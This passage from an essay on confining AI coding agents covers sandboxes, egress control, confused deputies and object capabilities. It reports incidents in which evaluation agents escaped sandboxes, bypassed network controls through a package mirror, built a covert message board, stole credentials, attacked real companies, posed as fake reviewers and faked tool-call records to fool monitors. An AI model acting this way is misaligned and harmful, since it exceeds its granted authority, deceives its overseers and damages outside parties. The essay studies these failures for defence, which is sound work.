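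Docker, best known for containers, runs coding agents in small virtual machines instead. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent has administrator rights inside the machine because the protection comes from the hypervisor, not from restrictions within the machine. The agent can't reach the host's processes or any host files the user hasn't shared. It also gets its own copy of the Docker software, since access to the host's copy would give it access to the user's full environment.

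Docker also describes the gaps in this isolation. If the user shares a project folder directly, there is "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem". Tools that the user installs on the host and connects to the agent run with the host's permissions. Several sandboxes can share a store of instructions and scripts, and an agent in a sandbox with write access can change what agents in the other sandboxes later use. An agent can also put text on the user's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

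In clone mode, the agent gets a read-only view of the project and works on a private copy. The developer's files stay the same until the developer fetches the agent's changes. The agent can still read the project folder, including any passwords in untracked files there.

### Files that other programs trust

A shared folder can give an agent authority over the host even if the sandbox enforces every file rule. Suppose the agent may write only to the project folder, and it edits a file there that lists the commands for building the program. The sandbox allows the edit. When the developer later builds the program, the build tool runs those commands on the host with the developer's full access. The agent had permission only to write the file, but its authority included whatever the build tool would do with that file. The build tool is another confused deputy, like the deployment program in the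 invented example.

Besides build files, Docker's list includes editor settings, files that run automatically when a developer saves work to a repository, and AI tool configuration. Some of these don't appear among the changes that developers normally review. Docker recommends treating everything the agent has modified like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises research that the company Pillar Security published in July 2026, in which the agent never left its sandbox but a trusted program later ran a file the agent had written.

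One defence is to list the dangerous files and block changes to them. Claude Code's sandbox does this for its own settings, even in folders that the agent may otherwise change, because a command that edited those settings "could grant itself permissions". But whoever writes the list has to know every file that any program on the host trusts. The list can also go out of date during a session. On Linux, the standalone version of Anthropic's sandbox builds it once, at launch, so it misses projects that the agent creates later.

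Another defence is to hold back all changes until something has checked them. Clone mode does this for a whole project, while *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a virtual machine that requires a separate decision for each file. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can record a command's changes and then apply or discard them. This defence doesn't require a complete list of dangerous files. However, a reviewer who approves a harmful build file gives the agent the same authority as before.

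### Why authority limits need isolation

Companies that limit an agent's permissions still need sandboxes, because some program has to enforce each permission, and that program runs on a machine. If the agent can take over the machine, it can rewrite the rules, switch off the check or use the credentials that the enforcing program holds. Every limit on authority therefore depends on the agent being unable to control whatever enforces it.

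Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the inner kernel and four inside it. If the agent gained full control of the inner system, only the two outside would still work. Anthropic kept the other four minimal for that reason.

Many agents do not separate their access checks from the code those checks restrict. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four assistants of the type made popular by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with a user's files and accounts. In all four, the code that decides which files the agent may open ran with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over the text-processing code can therefore bypass the file checks. An operating system avoids this by keeping its access checks in the kernel, out of reach of the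 programs they restrict.

Isolation also removes powers that nobody thought to list. A company that tried to restrict every saved login on a laptop would probably miss some. A virtual machine starts with no saved logins, and the owner adds only what the task needs.

Isolation can also be used to limit authority. Wang and Zheng point out that one sandbox can't make an agent safe if a single step needs private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out. They propose splitting such a task into stages with different sandboxes, so that no stage both sees the untrusted text and has network access.

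The argument requires the machine that enforces a limit to be out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't always require the agent's own code to be in a sandbox. For example, if a code host's servers restrict a token to one branch, the restriction holds even if the agent controls the entire laptop it runs on, provided that the laptop holds no credential with broader access and the agent can't break into the servers.

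### The invented agent behind each layer

All four layers limit where the hypothetical coding agent's code runs, though some do so more reliably than others. The limits hold without the agent's cooperation, but only as long as it can't find a flaw in them, and an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox in 2026. On the other two questions, none of them does better than the flawless virtual machine, because the token is still inside and gives the agent access to 40 repositories and 12 production services.

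Suppose the company removes the token, cuts the network connection and instead shares a developer's project folder with the virtual machine. The agent then has direct access only to that folder on the host. But the developer's laptop has access to the same 40 repositories, and it will run the agent's build file the next time she builds the program. The cautious bound is still 40 repositories and 12 production services, even though the sandbox holds no credential.

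In clone mode, the agent's changes stay in its clone until she fetches them. If she then builds the program on her laptop, any harmful command she has missed could run there. She could instead build and test it in a second virtual machine with no credentials or network access, and copy only the lines she has checked to the assigned branch. The agent could then affect only that branch, unless she misjudges a harmful line and somebody merges or runs it.

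## Network access and the powers found outside

A coding agent usually needs a network connection, if only to install software, and whatever it does through that connection happens outside the sandbox. Egress control, a form of compute isolation, determines where traffic leaving the sandbox can go. But in several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, agents that started with very few powers got online and gained more there, and the damage came from that authority.

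### Four ways to control egress

The strictest option is to give the sandbox no route to any outside machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills. The one exception is a connection to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. An agent with no route out can't use a stolen password, because it can't reach the service that accepts it.

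A looser option is a destination list, where a gateway outside the sandbox passes traffic to approved addresses and drops the rest. Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork that approving an address also approves every function available there. For example, an agent that can reach a code host to download a library may also be able to open an account there and post comments.

A package mirror is an internal server that hands out copies of public software packages. If the mirror doesn't have a package yet, it downloads it from the public registry. The agent can therefore install software without its own route to the internet, and it can't publish anything to the registry. However, the mirror has to be online, which gives it a power the agent lacks and makes it a possible confused deputy.

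With cached web access, a service fetches web pages for the agent. If the service returns only stored copies, the agent can read the page but can't affect the site. If it fetches pages live, the agent's request reaches the site, including any text the agent put in it. The agent may then be able to change things on the site, unless the service forwards only requests to read pages.

Lampson's transitivity rule applies to the gateway, the mirror and the cache, since the confined agent calls all of them.

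### The powers of a member of the public

Security engineers have long worried that data can leak out through open connections, but an agent can also use them to gain powers. Anyone on the internet can open free accounts, publish code and write to strangers. Online services grant these powers to whoever signs up, so the powers don't appear on any list of what the agent's owner has permitted.

People accidentally publish passwords and tokens in code, datasets and old forum posts, and an agent that finds them can often use them. The agent's authority on the open internet therefore includes what its owner granted, what any member of the public can do, what those passwords and tokens allow, and what its use of these powers leads other people and programs to do.

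Suppose the company in the invented example replaces the coding agent's token with one that can write only to the assigned branch. The agent can now change one repository and no production services. The company then gives the virtual machine full internet access so that the agent can look up documentation. If the agent finds a key to all 40 repositories that a developer once left in a public file, it can again change all 40 repositories and 12 production services. An auditor who checked only the agent's own token would miss this. Even without a key, the agent could propose a harmful change to an open-source library that the company's programs download.

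### The AI Security Institute: online by design

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test behind it. Staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI tries to break into, and had run seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

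No agent escaped from the sandbox or tried to. The staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It opened a GitHub account and proposed the code. It then used another account to pose as an independent reviewer who approved of the change, and wrote to the maintainers under invented names. The agent did all of this using only powers that GitHub and email providers give to the public.

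The agent could gain authority over the project only with a maintainer's approval, and a maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but says several cases came close to causing it, because people's vigilance stopped the agents and no technical barrier would reliably have done so. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

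Better instructions might have helped, but probably not reliably. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, the model mostly answered that the attack would harm a real person.

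Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked under conditions where they said an attack would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this may be partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested. These results are a reason not to count a model's judgement about what is real or in scope as a limit on its authority.

### Anthropic: online by mistake

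Anthropic's four incidents all happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner, and the agents were supposed to be offline. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, from January 2026. According to the company, the four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

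A Mythos 5 run is the clearest example of an agent starting with no outside powers and acquiring them. The model wanted an email address, but the provider required a phone number. The model tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and opened an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of those systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

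Neither Anthropic nor its partner had granted the model any of these powers. A free account let the model publish the package, the systems that installed the package ran the code in it with their own access, and a leaked credential gave the model access to the database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target in its exercise, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the evaluation company Irregular, describes the same kind of mistake in an environment that Irregular had designed. Its staff believed that an invented company name belonged to nobody, but the name matched a real domain, and models considered attacking that domain in a small fraction of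 cases.

In one of the other two incidents, an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The research model stopped once it identified its surroundings as real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The incidents required both bad behaviour by the models and a missing barrier, and the barrier was much easier to fix.

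Anthropic now asks evaluators to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. Claude had been told it had no access when it did, which may have led it to doubt whether the systems it found were real.

### OpenAI: a message board, then a way out

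OpenAI ran its research agents in separate containers. Many of them had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package mirror, a product called Artifactory. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for this mirror.

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note on the mirror asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents built it using the credential they had been given, on a service they were supposed to use, without exploiting any flaw.

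This was already a failure of authority isolation, although the containers were intact. Each agent had permission to write to a shared server, and because other agents read and acted on what was there, each could also influence the others. In Lampson's terms, the mirror was a storage channel between programs that were supposed to be separate.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. Other agents went online that day through OpenAI's cached web service, which some workloads were allowed to use, and made changes on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The service had evidently forwarded requests to make changes as well as requests to read pages. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the attack in July.

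| Date (2026) | Credential | How the agents got it | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | shared credential for the package mirror | from OpenAI | a message board |
| 26 May | six Hugging Face user tokens | exposed on the internet | a new repository and a relay for web traffic |
| 26 June | administrator credential for the mirror | through a flaw in the mirror | control of the mirror |
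| 9 July | login for an account at a storage service | exposed on the internet | a place to keep files and stolen credentials |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user credentials | exposed in a public dataset | write access to Hugging Face accounts |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal credentials | from its production systems | private code, cloud accounts and the company's private network |
| 19 July | OpenAI's cloud credentials | from a compromised machine | 956 entries in OpenAI's own store of secrets |

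After the mirror failed under heavy use on 4 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had administrator control of it. They rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how this was possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the assessment with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents wrote messages as folder names on the mirror, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. They therefore still had the authority to communicate after the shared credential was removed. As METR understands it, the mirror's makers never specifically designed it to hide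 users' activity from one another.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it until it bypassed them through the mirror. That day, agents also took over a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the public. Over the next few days, they combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers (programs that process users' datasets) and download four private code repositories.

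The message board let agents share these powers. Between 8 and 13 July, METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked. When one agent posted a working credential, agents in other containers could use it too. A limit on what each agent can do by itself would not have covered this sharing.

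Unlike the agents in the other incidents, these don't seem to have relied on new accounts. They tried to create some, but OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of the attempts succeed.

On 13 July, agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private repositories and trigger its automated workflow, much as the hypothetical coding agent might trigger its company's deployment program. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached production. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after a security alert about activity on its internal systems.

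### Why evaluators allowed internet access

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that treating the three disclosures as the same problem would lead to the wrong remedies. A stronger virtual machine would have made no difference at UK AISI, where internet access was part of the design. Checking the configuration would have been enough at Anthropic's partner. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but its agents got around the block through a supporting service.

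UK AISI says it gave its agents internet access because they had to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions of a capable human attacker, who would have the internet. It says such settings were common in tests of advanced models. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI gave similar reasons. Some workloads needed web pages or software packages, and the company tried to balance security against usefulness.

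These reasons justify different amounts of access. A package mirror that only hands out software would cover most downloads. Copying a human attacker's conditions is a better argument for open access, but the evaluators were testing whether a model could break into the range, which didn't require the power to write to real bystanders. A simulated internet could provide some of the missing realism, although Järviniemi and colleagues found that models often recognise simulations, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

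Willison was surprised that UK AISI had no network sandboxing. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that the hacking filters were also switched off. The institute uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff will now have to justify internet access each time.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its remedies in August 2026. Some were emergency measures from July, and the rest belong to a longer plan. Most of the remedies involve compute isolation or monitoring.

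| | Emergency measures in July | The longer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | small virtual machines for all research workloads of this kind; at first, no outbound connections | virtual machines for high-risk code; two independent layers of network control; few approved destinations |
| Authority | no shared mirror credential in new workloads; fewer kinds of request to the mirror; later, no mirror at all | workloads and compromised services cannot change their own network limits |
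| Monitoring | a review of what the agents had done | automated reading of models' reasoning; alerts on account and network activity; staff on call day and night; tools to halt tests quickly |

The plan also includes changes to training, which leave the agents' authority as it was.

Removing the shared credential on 5 and 6 July and restricting requests to the mirror come closest, of all these measures, to narrowing what a workload's credentials permit. The longer plan also takes away one power by preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. OpenAI calls least privilege as vital as ever, but it doesn't mention giving each workload its own credential, or giving credentials a narrower scope or a shorter life. It may have made such changes without publishing them.

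On 19 July, agents that had taken over a machine stole OpenAI's own cloud credentials and used them to read 956 secrets. Stronger virtual machines make such a takeover less likely, but they don't limit how many secrets stolen credentials can open. If these credentials had opened only the few secrets their rightful users needed, the same break-in would have exposed far fewer.

Monitoring leaves an agent's powers in place until somebody acts on an alert. On 27 June, a tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment, and staff traced it to a hacking test that was using the mirror as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

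Monitors also need accurate records. METR found that agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but better fakes would be harder to detect. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI was discussing cheating in training, so the two findings may concern different runs.

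### What limits at home can do about powers found elsewhere

A company can restrict only the powers it controls. For example, GitHub decides what a new GitHub account can do, and the scope of a leaked token depends on the service that issued it and the person who created it. If an agent finds that token, restricting the agent's own credentials doesn't limit what the token allows.

Restricting internal services can still make it harder for agents to start working together. OpenAI's agents were able to build their message board because they could all write to a server that the others could read. A download-only package mirror that hid each agent's activity from the others would have removed that opportunity. The agents might have found another shared service, but they would have had to look for it with less help from one another.

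A company can also protect its own systems from powers acquired outside. The company in the invented example could search public sites for its keys and cancel any it finds. It could also require a person to approve every deployment, so that a found key to 40 repositories would no longer be enough to change 12 production services. These steps protect only the company, and would not have protected Hugging Face, the open-source maintainers or the security company with the database.

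To protect outsiders, the company has to control outbound traffic, because an agent can't use a key it finds if it can't reach the service that accepts it. A gateway could also reject requests that carry a credential the company didn't issue, if it can read the traffic. This wouldn't stop an agent from signing up for a new account, so the gateway would also have to block requests that change anything on an outside site. Some changes could still get through, because some sites make changes in response to what looks like a request to read a page.

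Suppose the hypothetical coding agent has its narrow token and can connect only to the code host and a mirror that does nothing but hand out packages. It can then affect only one branch, assuming the mirror and the code host enforce their limits and nobody merges or runs a harmful change. With an open connection, nobody can reliably say how much the agent could affect, because that depends on which keys strangers have left exposed and who might believe a message from the agent.

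## Object capabilities: power only through references

Object-capability systems are meant to let an analyst list everything a program might affect. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program in such a system can affect the outside world only through the references it holds, so an analyst can bound its authority by following those references outwards.

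### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a software blog, suggests that the idea probably goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who were designing for machines that ran many people's programs at once. In their design, the supervisor, a core program much like a modern kernel, kept a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it. A program used an object by giving the position of its entry, so it couldn't use any object that wasn't on its list.

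Common operating systems mostly rely on ambient authority instead, deciding what a program may do by the account it runs under. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about how this can go wrong, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX, and they could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers made the compiler record them in a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, including BILL, which held the company's billing records.

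A customer who had learned of BILL named it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because of the compiler's licence. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to BILL but had authority to do so through the compiler. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties, with some power from each, and had no way to specify to the operating system which power it was using.

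Hardy considered making the compiler check file names and found that every version failed. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX either, because some customers might have legitimate access to that directory. If it refused only BILL, someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared.

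Checking the caller's identity doesn't work either. In *Object Capabilities*, a set of university lecture slides, Heiser (2025) writes out the check Unix makes and a more general one for access control lists, which are attached to resources and specify who may use them and how. Both checks depend only on who is asking, what kind of access they want, and what the resource's settings allow. The table applies four identity rules to the compiler's requests. It assumes that the customer can't write to SYSX and that the compiler's licence covers only SYSX.

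| Who must have permission | Statistics to STAT (should succeed) | Debugging output to the customer's own file (should succeed) | Debugging output to BILL (should fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the compiler | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| the customer | fails | succeeds | fails |
| either one | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| both | fails | fails | fails |

None of the rules gets all three right. Tymshare could have protected the billing records by limiting the licence to STAT, but a customer could then have named STAT as the debugging file and overwritten the statistics. The legitimate and harmful requests would have come from the same program, run by the same customer, for the same file. The only difference would have been who had chosen the file, and the operating system couldn't detect that.

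Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two powers it was using. This solved the compiler's problem, but some other programs drew power from more than two sources, and some powers had nothing to do with files. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, argues more generally that access lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information gets lost as requests pass between them. It attributes two common attacks on websites to this failure.

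With capabilities, whoever installs the compiler gives it a reference to STAT. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a reference to the output file instead of its name. Customers have no reference to BILL or STAT, so they can't pass one. The compiler writes statistics using the first reference and debugging output using the second, and the operating system doesn't need to check any account. Hardy's capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage.

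The deployment program in the invented example has the same problem as the compiler. Suppose it held no production credential of its own and instead required each release request to include a reference to the service being updated. The coding agent could still merge changes into 40 repositories, but its merges would no longer change any of the 12 production services, because the agent would have no references to them.

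Capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. A badly written compiler could still send debugging output to the reference meant for statistics. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks for programming languages and show that capabilities can't prevent all of them. Confused deputy vulnerabilities are also hard to find. In a 2019 mailing-list thread, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, the computer scientist Mark Miller wrote that he knew of no automated tool for detecting them.

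### Four ways to get a reference

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis, lists every way in which a program called Bob can come to hold a reference to another program, Carol:

1. Initial conditions: Bob already has the reference when the analysis begins.
2. Creation: Bob creates Carol and at first holds the only reference to her.
3. Endowment: Alice, who has a reference to Carol, creates Bob and builds a copy of that reference into him.
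4. Introduction: Alice has references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing the one to Carol.

Miller sums up the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Bob gains nothing by learning Carol's name or by running under a powerful account. Two groups of programs with no chain of references between them can never become connected. If a single program joins them, any new connection depends on what that program does.

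This makes some questions about the hypothetical coding agent much easier to answer. Suppose the agent starts with a reference to one branch, and the company wants to know whether it could ever gain direct access to another repository. The company would look for programs that can reach both the agent and that repository. If there are none, the agent can't gain direct access, however clever it is.

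Many programming languages already work partly this way, since their programs consist of objects that send messages to one another through references. To make the rule strict, a language must stop programs from forging references, reading another object's private data or communicating through shared global variables. C++ fails because a program can turn an ordinary number into a reference. Java fails partly because any part of a program may change its global variables. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, says that the model is not more widely used mainly because programmers find such variables convenient.

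### How much power it takes to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the `cp` command, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) passes two file names to `cp`, which then opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file, `cp` needs access to every file the user can read or write. In the `cat` command, the shell opens the two files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are references to open files, so `cat` doesn't need the file names.

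If a user can read and overwrite 10,000 files, a malicious `cp` could destroy all of them. Restricting its access to prevent this would also stop it from copying some file the user might name. If `cat` had only its two descriptors, the worst it could do is put the wrong contents into bar.txt, which the user had already told it to overwrite.

On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` can also destroy all 10,000 files, because both programs run with the full power of the user's account. Miller and Shapiro say that capability systems differ from ordinary ones mainly in removing the power that comes with the account, since passing references is already common.

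Miller argues that this is also better than a sandbox with a fixed policy. Someone has to write that policy before the program runs, often without knowing which files it will need, so they tend to allow too much. With references, a request can include the access it needs. A coding agent's file tool that accepts any path the model writes is like `cp`. It could be more like `cat` if the user or the harness opened the files for each step and passed the tool only those.

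### Wrappers

A reference gives full use of whatever it points to, which may be more than the holder needs. To grant less access, a programmer can write a wrapper, a small program that holds the reference and forwards only some requests. For example, a wrapper around a repository could forward changes to the assigned branch and refuse everything else. The company would then give the coding agent a reference to the wrapper but not to the repository. Passing on a narrower right than one holds is called attenuation. Other wrappers stop forwarding requests when their owner switches them off.

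A simple wrapper can leak. Suppose the agent asks for details of its branch, and the repository returns an object containing a reference to the whole repository. If the wrapper passes that object on, the agent can bypass the wrapper from then on. Miller describes a stronger kind of wrapper called a membrane, which puts a new wrapper around every reference that passes through it in either direction. Plain data, such as text and numbers, passes through unchanged.

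Wrappers let people add their own rules without changing the operating system. A mistake in a wrapper can expose only what that wrapper can reach, whereas a mistake in the kernel exposes everyone on the machine. Wrappers can also be stacked. If the agent starts a helper program, the agent can put a second wrapper around its own limited reference, and the company's limit still applies to the helper.

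However, wrappers make access harder to audit. A list of programs with permission to use the repository will show the wrapper but not the agent using it. Miller points out that such a list is misleading even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### Running a stranger's program

In this model, Lampson's confinement problem, in which a customer runs somebody else's program on private data, has a simple solution, at least for ordinary channels. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a pocket calculator before wireless. The buyer might not trust the manufacturer to get the sums right, but could see that the calculator had no wires to send data out.

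In the software version, Max sells a calculator program and Cassie wants to use it. Max supplies only code, which is data and contains no references. A loader, which turns code into a running program, combines Max's code with whatever references Cassie chooses. Max and Cassie must both trust the loader and the packaging around the code. The packaging carries a mark that other programs can't imitate, so Cassie can check that she has received code and nothing else. She can then run as many calculators as she likes, and they can't communicate with one another unless she connects them. The packaging also prevents Cassie from reading Max's code.

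The loader must not add powers of its own. Miller says this is another reason Java falls short, since some of its built-in names give a loaded program powers that the person loading it can't withhold. Like the definition of authority, this solution doesn't cover covert channels, so a calculator could still signal through the timing of its work.

If Max instead offered a calculator that was already running on his website, Cassie couldn't tell what else it was connected to. Similarly, a company that uses a language model on a provider's servers can choose the references for its agent's tools, but it can't check what the model is connected to there.

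### Two objections

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues reply to the objection that capabilities and access lists are equivalent. Permissions can be written as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists what that program may do with that resource. An access list is a column of this table and a capability list is a row, so both seem to hold the same information.

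Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows a single moment and leaves out how its entries change. In the access-list systems they know of, whoever owns a resource can edit its list, while a program with capabilities can pass on only the references it holds. Access lists also need a lasting name for every user, so in practice administrators grant access to accounts, not to each run of a program. Solitaire and a coding agent started from the same account therefore get the same powers.

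Miller and colleagues concede that some of these differences are habits of design, and that nothing in the table rules out access lists for individual program runs. But a program in an access-list system must always name a resource separately from its right to use it, which is how the customer could get Tymshare's compiler to write to BILL. Rajani and colleagues later proved that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

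The other objection is that capabilities can't confine anything, because any program can hand its powers to any other. It comes from a 1984 argument by Earl Boebert about a system with secret and public files. A public program may read and write public files. A secret program may read them but not write them, so that it can't leak secrets. In Boebert's attack, the public program saves its write capability for a public file in that file. The secret program reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets into the file.

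Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. In nearly all capability systems, the kernel or the programming language keeps capabilities separate from data. The designer can therefore block the attack by letting the secret program read data, but not capabilities, from public files. In the object-capability model, a program also needs a reference to another program before it can pass anything to that program. Researchers have formally verified confinement for EROS, an operating system built this way.

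Boebert was right about systems in which a capability is a string of bits that anyone can copy. The bearer tokens that today's agents use are such strings, so the reply to Boebert doesn't cover them. A company can limit the damage by making its tokens narrower, but that alone won't give it the benefits of object capabilities.

### Bounds on present and future authority

Drossopoulou and colleagues defined these ideas for a small programming language, which Koepe explains. Let P be a program, σ its current state (all its objects and their contents), and *o* one of the objects. The current permissions of *o* are the objects it has references to. Its current authority, CA(P, σ, *o*), contains every object whose contents *o* could change with one call, using only the references it has.

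Eventual authority covers the future:

EA(P, σ, *o*) = the union of CA(P, σ′, *o*) over every state σ′ that P can reach from σ,

counting only objects that already exist in σ. The definitions also include two larger sets as bounds. Behavioural authority, BA, considers every future state that fits a partial description of how the program behaves. Maximal authority, MA, considers every future state that the rules of the language allow. If the description is correct,

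CA ⊆ EA ⊆ BA ⊆ MA,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. MA corresponds to the cautious bound on authority, and BA to the tighter one that takes known behaviour into account. Miller prefers the behavioural bound, because the maximal one rejects too many safe designs.

Koepe gives an example with a counter. One object has a reference to the counter and can increase it. Another has a reference but contains no code that uses it, so it has permission without authority. A third has no reference to the counter but can cause the first object to increase it, so it has authority without permission.

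These definitions cover only a program's ability to change things. If a program reads customer records and sends them to a stranger's mailbox, it has authority over the mailbox but not, in this formal sense, over the records. Anyone worried about leaks needs to check separately what information a program can obtain.

The two bounds show what a company gains by checking a wrapper's code and what it risks if the check misses something. Suppose the coding agent has only a reference to the wrapper for its branch, and the wrapper uses the company's original token, which covers all 40 repositories.

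| The wrapper holds | Bound if the wrapper works as intended | Bound if the wrapper might do anything |
|---|---|---|
| the token for 40 repositories | one branch | 40 repositories and 12 production services |
| a reference to one repository that deploys automatically | one branch | one repository and one production service |

While the wrapper works, the agent can do the same things whether the wrapper holds the original token or a more limited one. But a faulty wrapper is far more dangerous if it holds the original token, so it makes sense to limit what the wrapper itself can reach, even if programmers have checked it carefully.

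### What references can't limit

The four rules restrict how powers spread but not how many powers a program has at the start. If the company starts the agent with a reference to its whole code host, the system will let the agent use all of it, so someone still has to work out what access the task needs.

A wrapper is only as good as its logic, and it can be hard even to state what it should guarantee. In *Policy as Types*, Meredith, Stay and Drossopoulou (2013) endorse an earlier argument that no existing specification method could express all the rules such systems need. Koepe's later survey lists several attempts to solve this problem, including a logic for proving that such programs are robust and a tool that searches for leaks.

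People can create connections that the system doesn't record. An agent may have a reference to only one colleague's inbox, but that colleague can forward a message, paste a password into a reply or run a script on another machine. In Miller's model, programs reach the outside world through devices, and the model doesn't cover what happens beyond them.

Passwords are a problem for the same reason as bearer tokens. Miller notes that knowledge, not permission, limits who can have data, so a program that can work out or find your private key has it. Between computers that don't trust one another, everything travels as data, so a link that carries data can also carry a capability. Miller concludes that a system can prevent Boebert's attack in that setting only if it ties a capability to something programs can't copy, such as the physical wire the message arrives on.

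In an object-capability system, a program needs a reference to use the network. But if the coding agent has an open connection to the code host and finds somebody's key to all 40 repositories, it can use the key over that connection. A wrapper that accepts only changes to one branch, and gives the agent no way to supply a key, would prevent this.

### Working systems and the link to AI safety

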